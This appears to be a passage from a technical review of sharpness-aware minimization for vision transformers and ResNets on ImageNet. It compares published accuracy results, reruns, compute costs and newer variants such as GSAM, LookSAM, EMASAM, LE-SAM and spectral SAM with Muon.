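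The optimizer is the best-supported cause, because the experiments change it while keeping the network fixed and the control with a fixed P supports the proposed mechanism. How much of the ImageNet gap the optimizer accounts for is unknown.

The decisive experiment would be to compute λ_max for a ResNet-152 trained with AdamW and for the SGD-trained ViT-B/16 that Chen and colleagues left out of their curvature tables.

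*Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (Zhong, Milsom and Murray, 2026) trained more recent networks that could also be compared, using Muon to train both ViT-S/16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. However, it measured sharpness only for a small ViT on CIFAR-100. Even the Muon runs used partly different optimizers. Muon updated most of the weight matrices, while AdamW updated the remaining parameters in the ViT and SGD updated them in the ResNet. In the ViT, these parameters included the patch embedding, which was the sharpest single part in the layer figures for ViT-B/16.

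## Accuracy experiments with sharpness-aware training

SAM flattens the minima of ViTs and also makes these networks much more accurate on ImageNet. In Chen and colleagues' runs, SAM raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 74.6% to 79.9% and that of Mixer-B/16 from 66.4% to 77.4%. ResNet-152 gained much less, from 78.5% to 79.3%. Other groups have since found similar gains for ViTs, though the size of the gain depends heavily on the perturbation radius ρ, the amount of training data and the augmentation.

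### Setup and main results

Chen and colleagues trained the networks from scratch with basic preprocessing and the recipes described earlier. They fixed the learning rate, weight decay and dropout before adding SAM, then tuned only ρ. If anything, this order favours the baseline, because SAM used settings chosen for ordinary training. The published MLP-Mixer recipe relies on strong augmentation, so they removed the augmentation and searched over 24 combinations of settings.

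| Network | Weights (millions) | Accuracy without SAM | Accuracy with SAM | Gain (points) | ρ used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 76.0% | 76.7% | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 78.5% | 79.3% | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-152x2 (twice the channels) | 236 | 79.3% | 81.1% | 1.8 | 0.05 |
| ViT-S/32 | 23 | 68.4% | 70.5% | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| ViT-S/16 | 22 | 74.4% | 78.1% | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| ViT-S/8 | 22 | 76.0% | 81.3% | 5.3 | 0.15 |
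| ViT-B/32 | 88 | 69.5% | 73.6% | 4.1 | 0.15 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 74.6% | 79.9% | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Mixer-S/16 | 18 | 68.8% | 72.9% | 4.1 | 0.15 |
| Mixer-B/32 | 60 | 62.5% | 72.4% | 9.9 | 0.35 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 59 | 66.4% | 77.4% | 11.0 | 0.6 |

Chen and colleagues report SAM's result for the best ρ they tried, apparently chosen using the same validation images, which could inflate the gain. This can't explain much of it, because even the worst of the four values they tried for ViT-B/16 added 2.9 points, and the gain was 6.2 points on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set built to resemble the original.

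Chen and colleagues claim in their title that ViTs outperform ResNets, and with SAM, ViT-B/16 beats ResNet-152 by 0.6 points and ViT-S/16 beats ResNet-50 by 1.4. But these margins depend on how the ResNets are trained. Foret and colleagues had already reached 80.8% with ResNet-152 and SAM in 100 epochs, also without strong augmentation. They used label smoothing, a lower weight decay and a larger ρ. Their ResNets also kept improving with longer SAM training, while Chen and colleagues stopped at 90 epochs. Chen and colleagues' results are good evidence that SAM closes the ViT's accuracy gap under basic preprocessing, but weaker evidence that it puts the ViT ahead.

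### Flatter minima and a higher training loss

SAM reduced both measures of sharpness in all three networks that Chen and colleagues measured. The last row is calculated from the reported values.

| | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ_max | 179.8 → 42.0 | 738.8 → 20.9 | 1644.4 → 22.5 |
| Training loss | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.82 | 0.45 → 0.97 |
| Mean training loss after random noise | 2.39 → 2.16 | 6.66 → 0.96 | 7.78 → 1.01 |
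| Rise due to the noise | 1.53 → 1.26 | 6.01 → 0.14 | 7.33 → 0.04 |

With SAM, the ViT's λ_max is half the ResNet's. This reversal is little evidence of a difference between the architectures, because the ViT was trained with a ρ ten times as large.

SAM raised the training loss in every case, so its benefit does not come from fitting the training images better. Zhong and colleagues saw the same pattern in accuracy. In their ViT-S/16, SAM lowered training accuracy from 92.4% to 91.0% and raised validation accuracy from 74.3% to 79.2%, shrinking the gap from about 18 points to about 12. SAM therefore acts as a regularizer here, which fits poorly with the idea that ViTs lag mainly because they are hard to optimize. If optimization were the main problem, a better training method should lower the training loss.

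### Reruns by other groups

Most of Chen and colleagues' results come from single runs, so later repetitions matter. Zhong and colleagues ran the most careful one, with basic preprocessing and three random seeds. They tuned the ordinary optimizer first and then only ρ. Liu, Mai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, and Becker, Altrock and Risse (2024), in *Momentum-SAM*, trained ViTs with ordinary SAM as a baseline for their variants, which need less computation. Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026), in *EMASAM*, did the same with basic preprocessing, but fixed ρ at 0.05.

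| Rerun | Network | Epochs | Without SAM | With SAM | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | ViT-S/16 | 300 | 74.3% | 79.2% | 4.9 |
| Zhong and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 120 | 77.4% | 78.0% | 0.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | ViT-S/16 | 300 | 74.9% | 77.6% | 2.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 300 | 74.7% | 79.8% | 5.1 |
| Becker and colleagues | ViT-S/16 | 300 | 73.0% | 78.2% | 5.2 |
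| Becker and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 90 | 73.0% | 77.7% | 4.7 |
| Ratchatorn and Tanaka | ViT-B/16 | 300 | 69.2% | 71.2% | 2.0 |
| Ratchatorn and Tanaka | ResNet-50 | 100 | 76.5% | 76.7% | 0.3 |

The standard deviation across Zhong and colleagues' random seeds was 0.09 points without SAM and 0.35 with it, so chance does not explain a gain of 4.9 points. The contrast between ViTs and ResNets also appears in both papers that trained the two architectures.

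Ratchatorn and Tanaka's ViT-B/16 is the outlier. Its small gain is probably due in part to ρ, because Chen and colleagues also gained only 2.9 points at 0.05. Its baseline is also more than five points below Chen and colleagues' baseline. Ratchatorn and Tanaka used the same peak learning rate and weight decay with a batch an eighth as large (512 images instead of 4,096), which may have hurt both the baseline and SAM runs. In the same experiment, testing a running average of the weights gave 71.0%, nearly as much as SAM, without a second gradient. I would not read much into this for a well-tuned ViT, but it shows that a simpler method can nearly match SAM when the settings are poor.

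The measured gain from SAM also depends on how well the baseline is tuned. In *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training*, Zhuang, Gong and colleagues (2022) retuned the learning rate and weight decay and got ViT-B/32 to 71.4% without SAM, where Chen and colleagues' figures imply 69.5%. In their main table, SAM reaches 73.6%, a gain of 2.2 points. In an appendix ablation, it reaches 75.8% against a baseline of 72.0%, a gain of 3.8 points. The main table's SAM figures are identical to Chen and colleagues' for every ViT and MLP-Mixer that both papers list, so they were probably copied, which would explain why the two gains differ.

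### Which networks gain most

Larger ViTs gain more than smaller ones with the same patch size. ViT-B/16 gains 5.3 points and ViT-S/16 gains 3.7, while ViT-B/32 gains 4.1 and ViT-S/32 gains 2.1. In ResNets, width seems to affect the gain more than depth does. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers gain 0.7 or 0.8 points, but those with doubled channels gain 1.5 to 2.4.

In the small ViT, gains are also larger with smaller patches, rising from 2.1 points with 32-pixel patches (49 per image) to 3.7 with 16-pixel, 4.0 with 14-pixel and 5.3 with 8-pixel patches (784 per image). The base-size MLP-Mixer shows no steady trend, with gains of 9.9, 11.0 and 10.4 points for patches of 32, 16 and 8 pixels.

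Adding convolutions to a ViT reduces the gain from SAM. The paper tests two hybrids that feed a ResNet-50's output into a ViT. R50-B/16 gained 2.7 points, about half as much as ViT-B/16, and R50-S/16 gained 1.2 points, about a third as much as ViT-S/16. The larger hybrid, R50-B/16, was no better than the smaller one without SAM (79.7% against 79.8%), but reached 82.4% with it, the highest ImageNet accuracy in the paper.

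ViT-S/8 and ResNet-50 both start at 76.0% accuracy and have a similar number of weights, but SAM adds 5.3 points to the ViT and only 0.7 to the ResNet. So the higher starting accuracy of networks with convolutions, which leaves them fewer errors to remove, can't fully explain why they gain less from SAM.

The ViT's large gain does not depend on AdamW either. With SGD as the base optimizer, SAM raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 71.5% to 79.1%, a gain of 7.6 points. SGD trailed AdamW by 3.1 points without SAM and by 0.8 with it. Chen and colleagues do not say how thoroughly they tuned the SGD run, so some of the 7.6 points may reflect a weak baseline. In Zhong and colleagues' runs with Muon, the gain was also larger for ViT-S/16 (5.0 points) than for ResNet-50 (0.8 points).

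The choice of ρ makes a big difference:

| ρ | 0 (no SAM) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 accuracy | 74.6% | 77.5% | 78.8% | 79.9% | 79.3% |

Mixer-B/16 kept improving up to ρ = 0.6, while the ResNets did best with ρ between 0.02 and 0.05. Foret and colleagues had called 0.05 a solid default, but using it would have lowered the accuracy of the ViT by 2.4 points and the MLP-Mixer by 7.9.

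The best ρ may also depend on how many images each perturbation uses. For ViT-S/16, Chen and colleagues settled on 0.1, while Zhong and colleagues searched from 0.3 upwards. Chen and colleagues used 128 processor cores, each computing a perturbation from 32 images, while Zhong and colleagues used eight processors with 512 images each. Neither group varied the number of images separately, so a ρ that works in one setup may not work in another.

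### Fewer images, larger gains

Chen and colleagues repeated the ViT-B/16 runs on random subsets of ImageNet, sampling the same fraction of each class. The last column gives the share of the baseline's errors that SAM removed, calculated from the accuracies.

| Training images | Without SAM | With SAM | Gain (points) | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 1.3 million) | 74.6% | 79.9% | 5.3 | 21% |
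| Half | 64.9% | 75.4% | 10.5 | 30% |
| A quarter | 52.4% | 66.8% | 14.4 | 30% |
| A tenth | 32.8% | 46.1% | 13.3 | 20% |

The gain grows as the training set shrinks to a quarter of ImageNet, then falls slightly with less data. The paper's text calls the improvement "proportional to the number of training images", which is almost certainly a slip, since its conclusion says that SAM's effect diminishes as the dataset grows. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (2021) also summarizes the vision experiments as showing that SAM helps more when there is less training data. The gain isn't exactly inversely proportional to the number of images either, because halving the data doubles the gain once, but halving it again adds less than four points.

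The other architectures show a similar pattern, with gains of different sizes. Mixer-B/16 gained 11.0 points on the full set, 17.1 on half, 25.6 on a quarter and 22.5 on a tenth. ResNet-152 gained 0.8, 1.4, 2.3 and 2.5 points on the same sets.

The gain shrinks with more data. When Chen and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with SAM, ViT-B/16 gained 1.4 points, Mixer-B/16 2.3 and ResNet-152 0.3. The comparison with the smaller dataset is imperfect, because they then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k without SAM, which could have undone some of its effect.

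For the subset runs, Chen and colleagues reduced the batch size along with the data, from 4,096 images to 2,048, 1,024 and 512, to keep the number of updates about the same. If they still spread each batch over 128 cores, each perturbation came from 32 images on the full set but only 4 on the smallest subset. Foret and colleagues had found that smaller groups make SAM more effective, so part of the larger gain on the subsets could come from the smaller groups. Chen and colleagues also kept the other settings from the full dataset, and a baseline tuned separately for each subset might have done better. Neither problem seems likely to account for a gain that nearly triples.

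Even with SAM, a ViT is less data-efficient than a ResNet. When both are trained with SAM on half of ImageNet, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-152 reach about the same accuracy (75.4% and 75.6%). On a tenth of ImageNet, ViT-B/16 is 11 points behind with SAM (46.1% against 57.1%) and almost 22 points behind without it.

### SAM and strong augmentation

Strong augmentation is the usual remedy for a ViT with too little data, and on the full dataset it works about as well as SAM. These are Chen and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16, with the mixup and RandAugment recipe described earlier:

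| Training images | Neither | SAM | Augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.6% | 79.9% | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| Half | 64.9% | 75.4% | 73.1% | 75.8% |
| A quarter | 52.4% | 66.8% | 63.2% | 65.6% |
| A tenth | 32.8% | 46.1% | 38.5% | 45.7% |

The 0.3-point difference between SAM and augmentation on the full set is within the usual variation between seeds. SAM is clearly better on the smaller sets, by 7.6 points on a tenth of the data.

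The gains from SAM and augmentation partly overlap. On all of ImageNet, SAM alone added 5.3 points and augmentation alone added 5.0, but together they added only 6.9. The best ρ also fell from 0.2 to 0.05 with augmentation. The combination did worse than SAM alone by 1.2 points on a quarter of the data and by 0.4 on a tenth, though the 0.4-point gap may be noise. Adding augmentation to SAM didn't help ResNet-152 on the full set either (78.9% with both, 79.3% with SAM alone). For the MLP-Mixer, however, the combination was best at every dataset size. It reached 78.1% on the full set and 51.0% on a tenth, compared with 77.4% and 43.5% for SAM alone.

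Chen and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16 on equal blends of two training images and counted how often it predicted a class that matched neither image. This happened for 57.9% of the blends after ordinary training, 39.6% after SAM and 21.4% after strong augmentation. The low rate after strong augmentation is expected, since it includes mixup, which trains the network on such blends. SAM's effect is more interesting because its training included no blended images.

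SAM also improved accuracy with supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to give images of the same class similar vectors and images of different classes dissimilar ones. Chen and colleagues trained the networks this way for 350 epochs, with an automatically chosen set of augmentations, and then trained a classifier on top for 90 more. SAM raised ViT-B/16 from 77.4% to 80.0%, ViT-S/16 from 77.0% to 78.1% and ResNet-152 from 79.7% to 80.0%. The best ViT result is only 0.1 points above the 79.9% from ordinary classification with SAM, so combining the two methods adds little accuracy for the extra training.

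### The cost of the second gradient

Each SAM step needs two gradients, so ordinary training should get twice as many steps for a fair comparison. Chen and colleagues trained the baselines for 600 epochs instead of 300 and report no effect on accuracy or robustness, though they give no figures. Zhuang and colleagues report that ViT-B/32 improved from 71.4% to 72.0% with the extra training, well below the 75.8% in their SAM ablation.

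Becker and colleagues' 90-epoch run supports the same conclusion. It reached 77.7% with ViT-B/16 using about as many gradient computations as 180 ordinary epochs, while Chen and colleagues got 74.6% from 300 ordinary epochs. The training recipes may differ in other ways, but three points is a large margin for a run with less computation.

Longer training is a weak baseline for SAM. Strong augmentation brought ViT-B/16 to 79.6% with one gradient per step instead of SAM's two, so it is a better choice than SAM for someone with a fixed compute budget and the full dataset. Later recipes without SAM reach even higher accuracy.

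In practice, training with SAM takes somewhat less than twice as long as training with AdamW alone. Liu and colleagues measured 59.7 seconds per epoch for ViT-B/16 with AdamW and 103.1 with SAM. The whole run took about 5 hours with AdamW and 8.6 with SAM. Using SAM only at every fifth step cut the time to 68.6 seconds per epoch but lost most of the accuracy gain, leaving accuracy at 75.7%. Their method, LookSAM, splits SAM's gradient into a part along the ordinary gradient and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part changes slowly, so LookSAM computes it every fifth step and reuses it in between. LookSAM reached 79.8% accuracy, the same as full SAM, in 70.5 seconds per epoch.

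Becker and colleagues avoid computing SAM's second gradient by perturbing the weights along the optimizer's momentum, its running average of past gradients. With the same number of epochs, this method achieved only part of SAM's gain, reaching 75.8% accuracy on ViT-S/16 compared with SAM's 78.2%. With the same amount of computation, it outperformed SAM on ViT-S/32, reaching 70.1% after 180 epochs compared with 69.1% for SAM.

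## Results with stronger training recipes and newer optimizers

Most of the evidence for SAM on ViTs comes from training with basic preprocessing, where ordinary training does badly. Stronger recipes without SAM now give higher accuracy than Chen and colleagues got with it, often with less computation. SAM probably still helps a ViT trained with moderate augmentation, and the gain was about two points in the best direct test. But nobody seems to have published a run that combines SAM with the strongest recipes.

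### A small ViT at 80% without SAM

Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k*, trained ViT-S/16 from scratch on ImageNet and reached 80.0% accuracy in 300 epochs, computing one gradient per step. Chen and colleagues had reached 78.1% with a network of the same size, using SAM and basic preprocessing.

The recipe makes a few small changes to the original one for ViTs. It uses batches of 1,024 images instead of 4,096. The classifier reads the average of the final patch vectors instead of a class token, and the position embeddings are fixed sine and cosine patterns instead of learned vectors. The training images also get a light dose of RandAugment and mixup. There is no dropout or stochastic depth. Beyer and colleagues then undid these changes one at a time:

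| Recipe | 90 epochs | 150 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 76.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Without RandAugment and mixup | 73.6% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| With learned position embeddings | 75.0% | 78.0% | 79.6% |
| With batches of 4,096 | 74.7% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| With a class token | 75.0% | 76.9% | 78.2% |
| Original recipe plus RandAugment and mixup | 71.6% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| Original recipe | 66.8% | 67.2% | 67.1% |

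Augmentation matters most. Removing it lowers the score by 6.3 points at 300 epochs and removes the benefit of training for longer. The other three changes contribute 0.4, 1.4 and 1.8 points.

A ViT-S/16 can therefore exceed 78.1% without SAM. The 150-epoch run above reached 78.5% with about a quarter of the computation of 300 epochs with SAM. The advantage also holds on ImageNet-V2, where the 300-epoch run without SAM scored 68.3% and the SAM-trained network scored 65.6%.

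Without augmentation, the improved recipe reaches only 73.7%, slightly less than the 74.4% that Chen and colleagues got without SAM, so the result does not show that SAM's gain came from a badly tuned baseline. In a more direct check by Zhong and colleagues, SAM raised accuracy by 4.9 points on a ViT-S/16 that already had average pooling and fixed position embeddings. These architectural changes therefore do not replace SAM, but augmentation can raise accuracy by a similar amount.

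Beyer and colleagues did not train with SAM, so their experiment doesn't show how much it would add to the 80.0%. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' ViT-B/16, where SAM added 5.3 points with basic preprocessing and 1.9 with strong augmentation. *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training* reports that SAM beat AdamW on ViT-B/32 at several strengths of mixup, even though the AdamW runs had twice as many epochs. SAM therefore keeps part of its advantage when augmentation is used, at least with these older recipes.

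### Base-size ViTs from 2022 to 2026

*Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2022) reports 82.2% for the larger ViT-B/16 after 300 epochs, using a ResNet-50 recipe adapted with a lower learning rate and a little stochastic depth. The result rose to 82.7% with 400 epochs and LayerScale, which multiplies the output of each attention or MLP layer by learned factors that start near zero. Neither run used SAM.

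Chen and colleagues' best result for this network was 81.5%, using both SAM and strong augmentation. With SAM alone, it scored 79.9% on the standard validation set and 67.5% on ImageNet-V2. Touvron and colleagues' network, trained for 300 epochs, scored 71.2% on ImageNet-V2. Their ViT-S/16 reached 79.7% with an ordinary class token, so reaching about 80% does not require average pooling either.

The bar has since risen further. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ViT-5*, reached 84.2% with a base-size network of 87 million weights trained only on ImageNet-1k. ViT-5 keeps the basic structure of a ViT but updates several components. It adds LayerScale, for instance, and encodes relative as well as absolute positions. The training has two stages:

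1. 800 epochs on 192-pixel images with LAMB, an optimizer for large batches. The augmentation includes mixup, CutMix and colour changes, and the network also uses stochastic depth.
2. 20 epochs on 224-pixel images with AdamW, RandAugment, mixup, CutMix and label smoothing.

The published settings for both stages contain no SAM.

Most of ViT-5's improvement over the SAM-trained ViT-B/16 probably comes from its training recipe, which largely follows that of DeiT-III. DeiT-III, a 2022 ViT whose main architectural change is LayerScale, reaches 83.8% at the same size.

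ViT-5's 800 epochs take less computation than 800 epochs at 224 pixels, because a 192-pixel image has 144 patches instead of 196 and takes roughly 73% of the computation to process. The two stages together take about as much computation as 610 ordinary epochs at 224 pixels, which is close to that of 300 epochs with SAM. With similar computation, ViT-5 reaches 84.2%, while Chen and colleagues' best run with SAM reaches 81.5%.

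With strong augmentation, longer training improves a ViT, so a fair baseline for SAM is a longer ordinary run that uses the same amount of computation. This mattered less with basic preprocessing, where doubling the number of ordinary epochs gained little.

We can only guess how much SAM would improve ViT-5, which has 84.2% accuracy. SAM removed 9% of the errors in Chen and colleagues' runs with strong augmentation, and the same reduction would add about 1.5 points to ViT-5's accuracy. The true gain could well be smaller, because ViT-5's recipe regularizes the network in more ways than theirs did.

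### GSAM and the surrogate gap

Several groups have tried to improve SAM. *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training* introduces GSAM because SAM can select a sharp minimum over a flat one. SAM minimizes the worst loss in a neighbourhood around the weights, and this can be lower at the sharp minimum if the loss at the centre of the neighbourhood is low enough.

If the loss rises by ½λ_maxρ² within a radius of ρ = 0.1, a minimum with a loss of 0.10 and λ_max = 40 has a worst nearby loss of 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. A flatter minimum with a loss of 0.30 and λ_max = 10 has a worst nearby loss of 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. SAM's objective is the worst nearby loss, so it favors the sharper minimum here.

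GSAM therefore also reduces the rise itself, which the paper calls the surrogate gap:

h(w) = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) − L(w).

In the example, the gap is 0.20 at the sharp minimum and 0.05 at the flat one. Minimizing the gap alone would be a mistake, because a flat region with a high loss also has a small gap. Adding the gap to SAM's objective as a penalty can also fail, because a step that shrinks the gap may raise the worst nearby loss.

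GSAM avoids this conflict by splitting the ordinary gradient into parts parallel and perpendicular to SAM's gradient. It descends along SAM's gradient and takes a small uphill step along the perpendicular part. To first order, this step raises L(w) without changing the worst nearby loss, so the gap shrinks.

In the earlier bowl example, the ordinary gradient at (0.1, 1) is (1, 1) and SAM's gradient is (1.71, 1.07). The part of the ordinary gradient perpendicular to SAM's gradient is about (−0.17, 0.27). Subtracting a fifth of it from SAM's gradient gives (1.74, 1.02), which puts slightly more weight on the steep direction. SAM has already computed both gradients, so GSAM needs no extra pass through the network.

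The paper follows Chen and colleagues' setup, with basic preprocessing:

| Network | AdamW | SAM | GSAM | Gain over AdamW (points) | Gain over SAM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/32 | 68.4% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | 74.4% | 78.1% | 79.5% | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 71.4% | 73.6% | 76.8% | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6% | 79.9% | 81.0% | 6.4 | 1.1 |

GSAM's gains over SAM are probably overstated, because GSAM also shrinks ρ as the learning rate falls and has an additional setting to tune. Its advantage on ViT-B/32 falls from 3.2 points to 1.0 when compared with the higher SAM score in the paper's ablation. Simply adding the gap as a penalty reached only 75.4%, so the perpendicular step seems to matter.

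### Removing the second gradient

LookSAM, described earlier, needs an average of 1.2 gradients per step. Its inventors also built a layer-by-layer version for large batches and used it to train ViTs with batches of about 64,000 images.

EMASAM, by Ratchatorn and Tanaka, needs only one gradient per step. It keeps a running average of the weights, w_avg, and computes the gradient at

w_avg + ρ(w − w_avg) / ‖w − w_avg‖.

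This point lies at distance ρ from the average, in the direction of the current weights. EMASAM applies the gradient computed there to the current weights and then updates the average. The idea is that averaged weights are more stable than current ones, so moving from the average towards the current weights should lead to a somewhat worse region. The direction also depends less on the noise in a single batch. EMASAM requires memory for a second copy of the weights.

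Ratchatorn and Tanaka compared several cheaper methods on ViT-B/16, with 300 epochs and basic preprocessing:

| Method | Gradients per step | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 69.2% |
| SAM on a random half of the steps | 1.5 on average | 69.6% |
| AdamW with averaged weights | 1 | 71.0% |
| SAM | 2 | 71.2% |
| Momentum-SAM | 1 | 71.6% |
| EMASAM | 1 | 72.0% |
| AE-SAM (SAM only where the local loss surface calls for it) | Between 1 and 2 | 72.1% |

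EMASAM gained 2.8 points over AdamW and 0.8 over SAM. Replacing the direction of the perturbation with a random one cut accuracy to 46.7%, so the direction matters.

The comparison with SAM is weak, though, because of the small ρ and the low baseline described earlier. EMASAM also uses averaged weights for testing, and averaging alone accounts for 1.8 points of its 2.8-point gain. The evidence for matching SAM with less compute is therefore stronger for LookSAM than for EMASAM.

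### Two methods from 2026 without ImageNet results for ViTs

In *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Chen and Zhou (2026) ask why SAM works even though it computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another. They argue that, from the current weights, SAM's gradient points more directly toward the nearby point with the highest loss than the ordinary gradient does.

In the bowl, for example, a step of length 1 from (0.1, 1) leads to a loss of 4.71 along the ordinary gradient and 5.66 along SAM's gradient. The highest loss at that distance is 6.60, so SAM's direction is better but still not very accurate. Reaching the worst point requires rotating about three times as far from the ordinary gradient as SAM does.

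Their method, XSAM, searches for this rotation by measuring the loss in 20 to 40 directions in the plane that contains the two gradients, then moves the weights away from the one with the highest loss. Because the best rotation changes slowly, XSAM repeats the search only once per epoch. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs took 2.43 hours with XSAM and 2.40 hours with SAM.

XSAM's accuracy gains are small. On ImageNet, it raised ResNet-50 from 77.04% with SAM to 77.22%. The only ViT in the comparison, a very small one trained on CIFAR-100, improved from 67.8% to 68.3%. Chen and Zhou give no AdamW result for this ViT.

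LE-SAM changes the radius instead of the direction. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, point out that SAM's perturbation raises the loss by about ρ‖∇L‖. During much of training, this term depends more on the length of the gradient than on curvature. LE-SAM fixes the rise in loss at a budget σ and computes the radius from it:

ρ = σ / ‖∇L‖.

With σ = 0.1, a gradient of length 2 gives a radius of 0.05, and one of length 0.5 gives 0.2. A cap prevents very large radii when the gradient is close to zero. The budget shrinks to zero at the end of training. Like SAM, the method needs two gradients per step.

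The paper argues that the first-order rise is now a constant, so that only curvature drives the additional part of the update. I don't think this argument works. Like SAM, LE-SAM holds the perturbation fixed when it computes the second gradient. That gradient is approximately

∇L + σH∇L / ‖∇L‖²,

where H is the Hessian. The second term is the gradient of σ log‖∇L‖. LE-SAM therefore still penalizes the length of the gradient, but it penalizes the logarithm of the length where SAM penalizes the length itself. This may be a better penalty, and the experiments favour it, but the method has not removed the influence of the gradient's length.

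On ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 76.0% accuracy with SGD, 76.7% with SAM and 77.4% with LE-SAM. For ViTs, Wang and colleagues only fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 that others had pretrained on ImageNet. Its CIFAR-100 accuracy was 88.3% with SGD, 89.3% with SAM and 89.7% with LE-SAM.

### SAM with Muon

Zhong and colleagues asked whether SAM should take into account the matrix structure of a network's weights. Ordinary SAM puts all the weights into one long vector and limits the length of the perturbation. Their variant limits the spectral norm (the largest singular value) of the perturbation to each weight matrix. If a perturbation has spectral norm ρ, it changes the layer's output by at most ρ for any input vector of length 1.

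To find the perturbation, write the gradient of one weight matrix as G = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. Under the linear approximation, the worst perturbation with spectral norm ρ is

ρUVᵀ,

which has the same directions as the gradient but gives them all equal strength. Suppose the gradient has singular values 3 and 0.3. If SAM perturbed only this matrix, the perturbation would have singular values of about 0.995ρ and 0.1ρ, so it would nearly ignore the weaker direction. The spectral perturbation has singular values ρ and ρ.

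Each matrix also gets its own limit on perturbation size. Ordinary SAM sets one limit for the whole network, so a matrix with small gradients barely moves. Muon equalizes singular values in the same way when it updates the weights, so Zhong and colleagues expected it to work well with this perturbation. Computing singular values at every step would be slow, so they approximate UVᵀ with three rounds of matrix multiplications.

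They tested every combination on ImageNet with basic preprocessing and three random seeds, training ViT-S/16 for 300 epochs and ResNet-50 for 120:

| Perturbation | ViT-S/16 with AdamW | ViT-S/16 with Muon | ResNet-50 with SGD | ResNet-50 with Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.26% | 74.95% | 77.35% | 77.05% |
| SAM | 79.17% | 79.97% | 77.99% | 77.84% |
| Spectral | 78.71% | 80.23% | 77.77% | 78.55% |

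Switching the ViT from AdamW to Muon adds 0.7 points, while SAM adds about five points with either optimizer. SAM therefore remains useful with the newer optimizer in this setting.

With Muon, the spectral perturbation beats ordinary SAM by 0.3 points for the ViT and 0.7 for the ResNet, but with AdamW it does worse than ordinary SAM. The ViT gain is several times the spread between seeds, though some of it could come from uneven tuning. Zhong and colleagues tried 4 radii for ordinary SAM and 24 combinations of two radii for the spectral version, and chose the best using the validation images.

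An additional experiment on ResNet-50 tested separate budgets without the spectral norm. Giving each matrix its own budget but measuring ordinary length reached 77.49% with Muon, less than ordinary SAM, so the improvement comes from equalizing the singular values. Nobody seems to have run this control on a ViT.

The best spectral perturbation was also much shorter than the best ordinary SAM perturbation. With Muon, the ViT did best with ρ = 0.7 for ordinary SAM and a radius of about 0.001 for the spectral version. If all 384 singular values of each matrix's perturbation reach that radius, the perturbation to the 48 matrices in the ViT's blocks has a total length of about 0.001 × √(384 × 48) ≈ 0.14. A perturbation that covers many directions can apparently work slightly better at a fifth of the length.

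The 80.23% accuracy is almost the same as what Beyer and colleagues got with light augmentation and half as many gradient computations. Zhong and colleagues left out mixup, CutMix and RandAugment to isolate the effect of the optimizer. This is a sensible way to compare perturbations, but it does not show whether the best one would improve a network trained with augmentation.

### How the variants compare

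All the runs in this table used 300 epochs and basic preprocessing. The AdamW and SAM figures in each row come from the paper that proposed the variant.

| Variant | Network | Gradients per step | AdamW | SAM | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAM | ViT-B/16 | 2 | 74.6% | 79.9% | 81.0% |
| LookSAM | ViT-B/16 | 1.2 on average | 74.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| EMASAM | ViT-B/16 | 1 | 69.2% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
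| Spectral SAM with Muon | ViT-S/16 | 2 | 74.3% | 79.2% | 80.2% |

The variants improve on SAM by at most about one point, much less than SAM's gain over AdamW in three of the four rows. Even the best result for ViT-B/16, GSAM's 81.0%, is below the 82.2% that Touvron and colleagues reached with one gradient per step. For training an accurate ViT on ImageNet alone, the choice of training recipe matters more than the choice of SAM variant.

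### Does anyone still train vision models with SAM?

It is unclear how many groups use SAM for large-scale vision training in 2026. Wang and colleagues trained ViT-5 without SAM and report no run with it, so their results do not show whether it would help. Beyer and colleagues left out SAM, dropout, stochastic depth and several other techniques because they wanted a simple baseline.

The extra computation for SAM's second gradient is a plausible reason to avoid it in large training runs. A group could use that computation for more epochs, more data or a larger network instead. The benefit may also be smaller at scale, as it was in Chen and colleagues' ImageNet-21k runs.

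Even a one-point gain in accuracy could justify SAM's extra training computation, because SAM adds no computation when the finished network is used. In Touvron and colleagues' 400-epoch runs, moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 raised accuracy from 82.7% to 84.0%, but the larger network needs 3.5 times as much computation per image, both in training and in use. A useful experiment would compare ViT-B/16 trained with their recipe and SAM to the same model trained without SAM for twice as many epochs.

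SAM adds less compute when used for fine-tuning, since the runs are short. The one-point gain on CIFAR-100 in the LE-SAM experiments suggests SAM can still help there, although a comparison on small images is weak evidence of what large vision projects do in practice.

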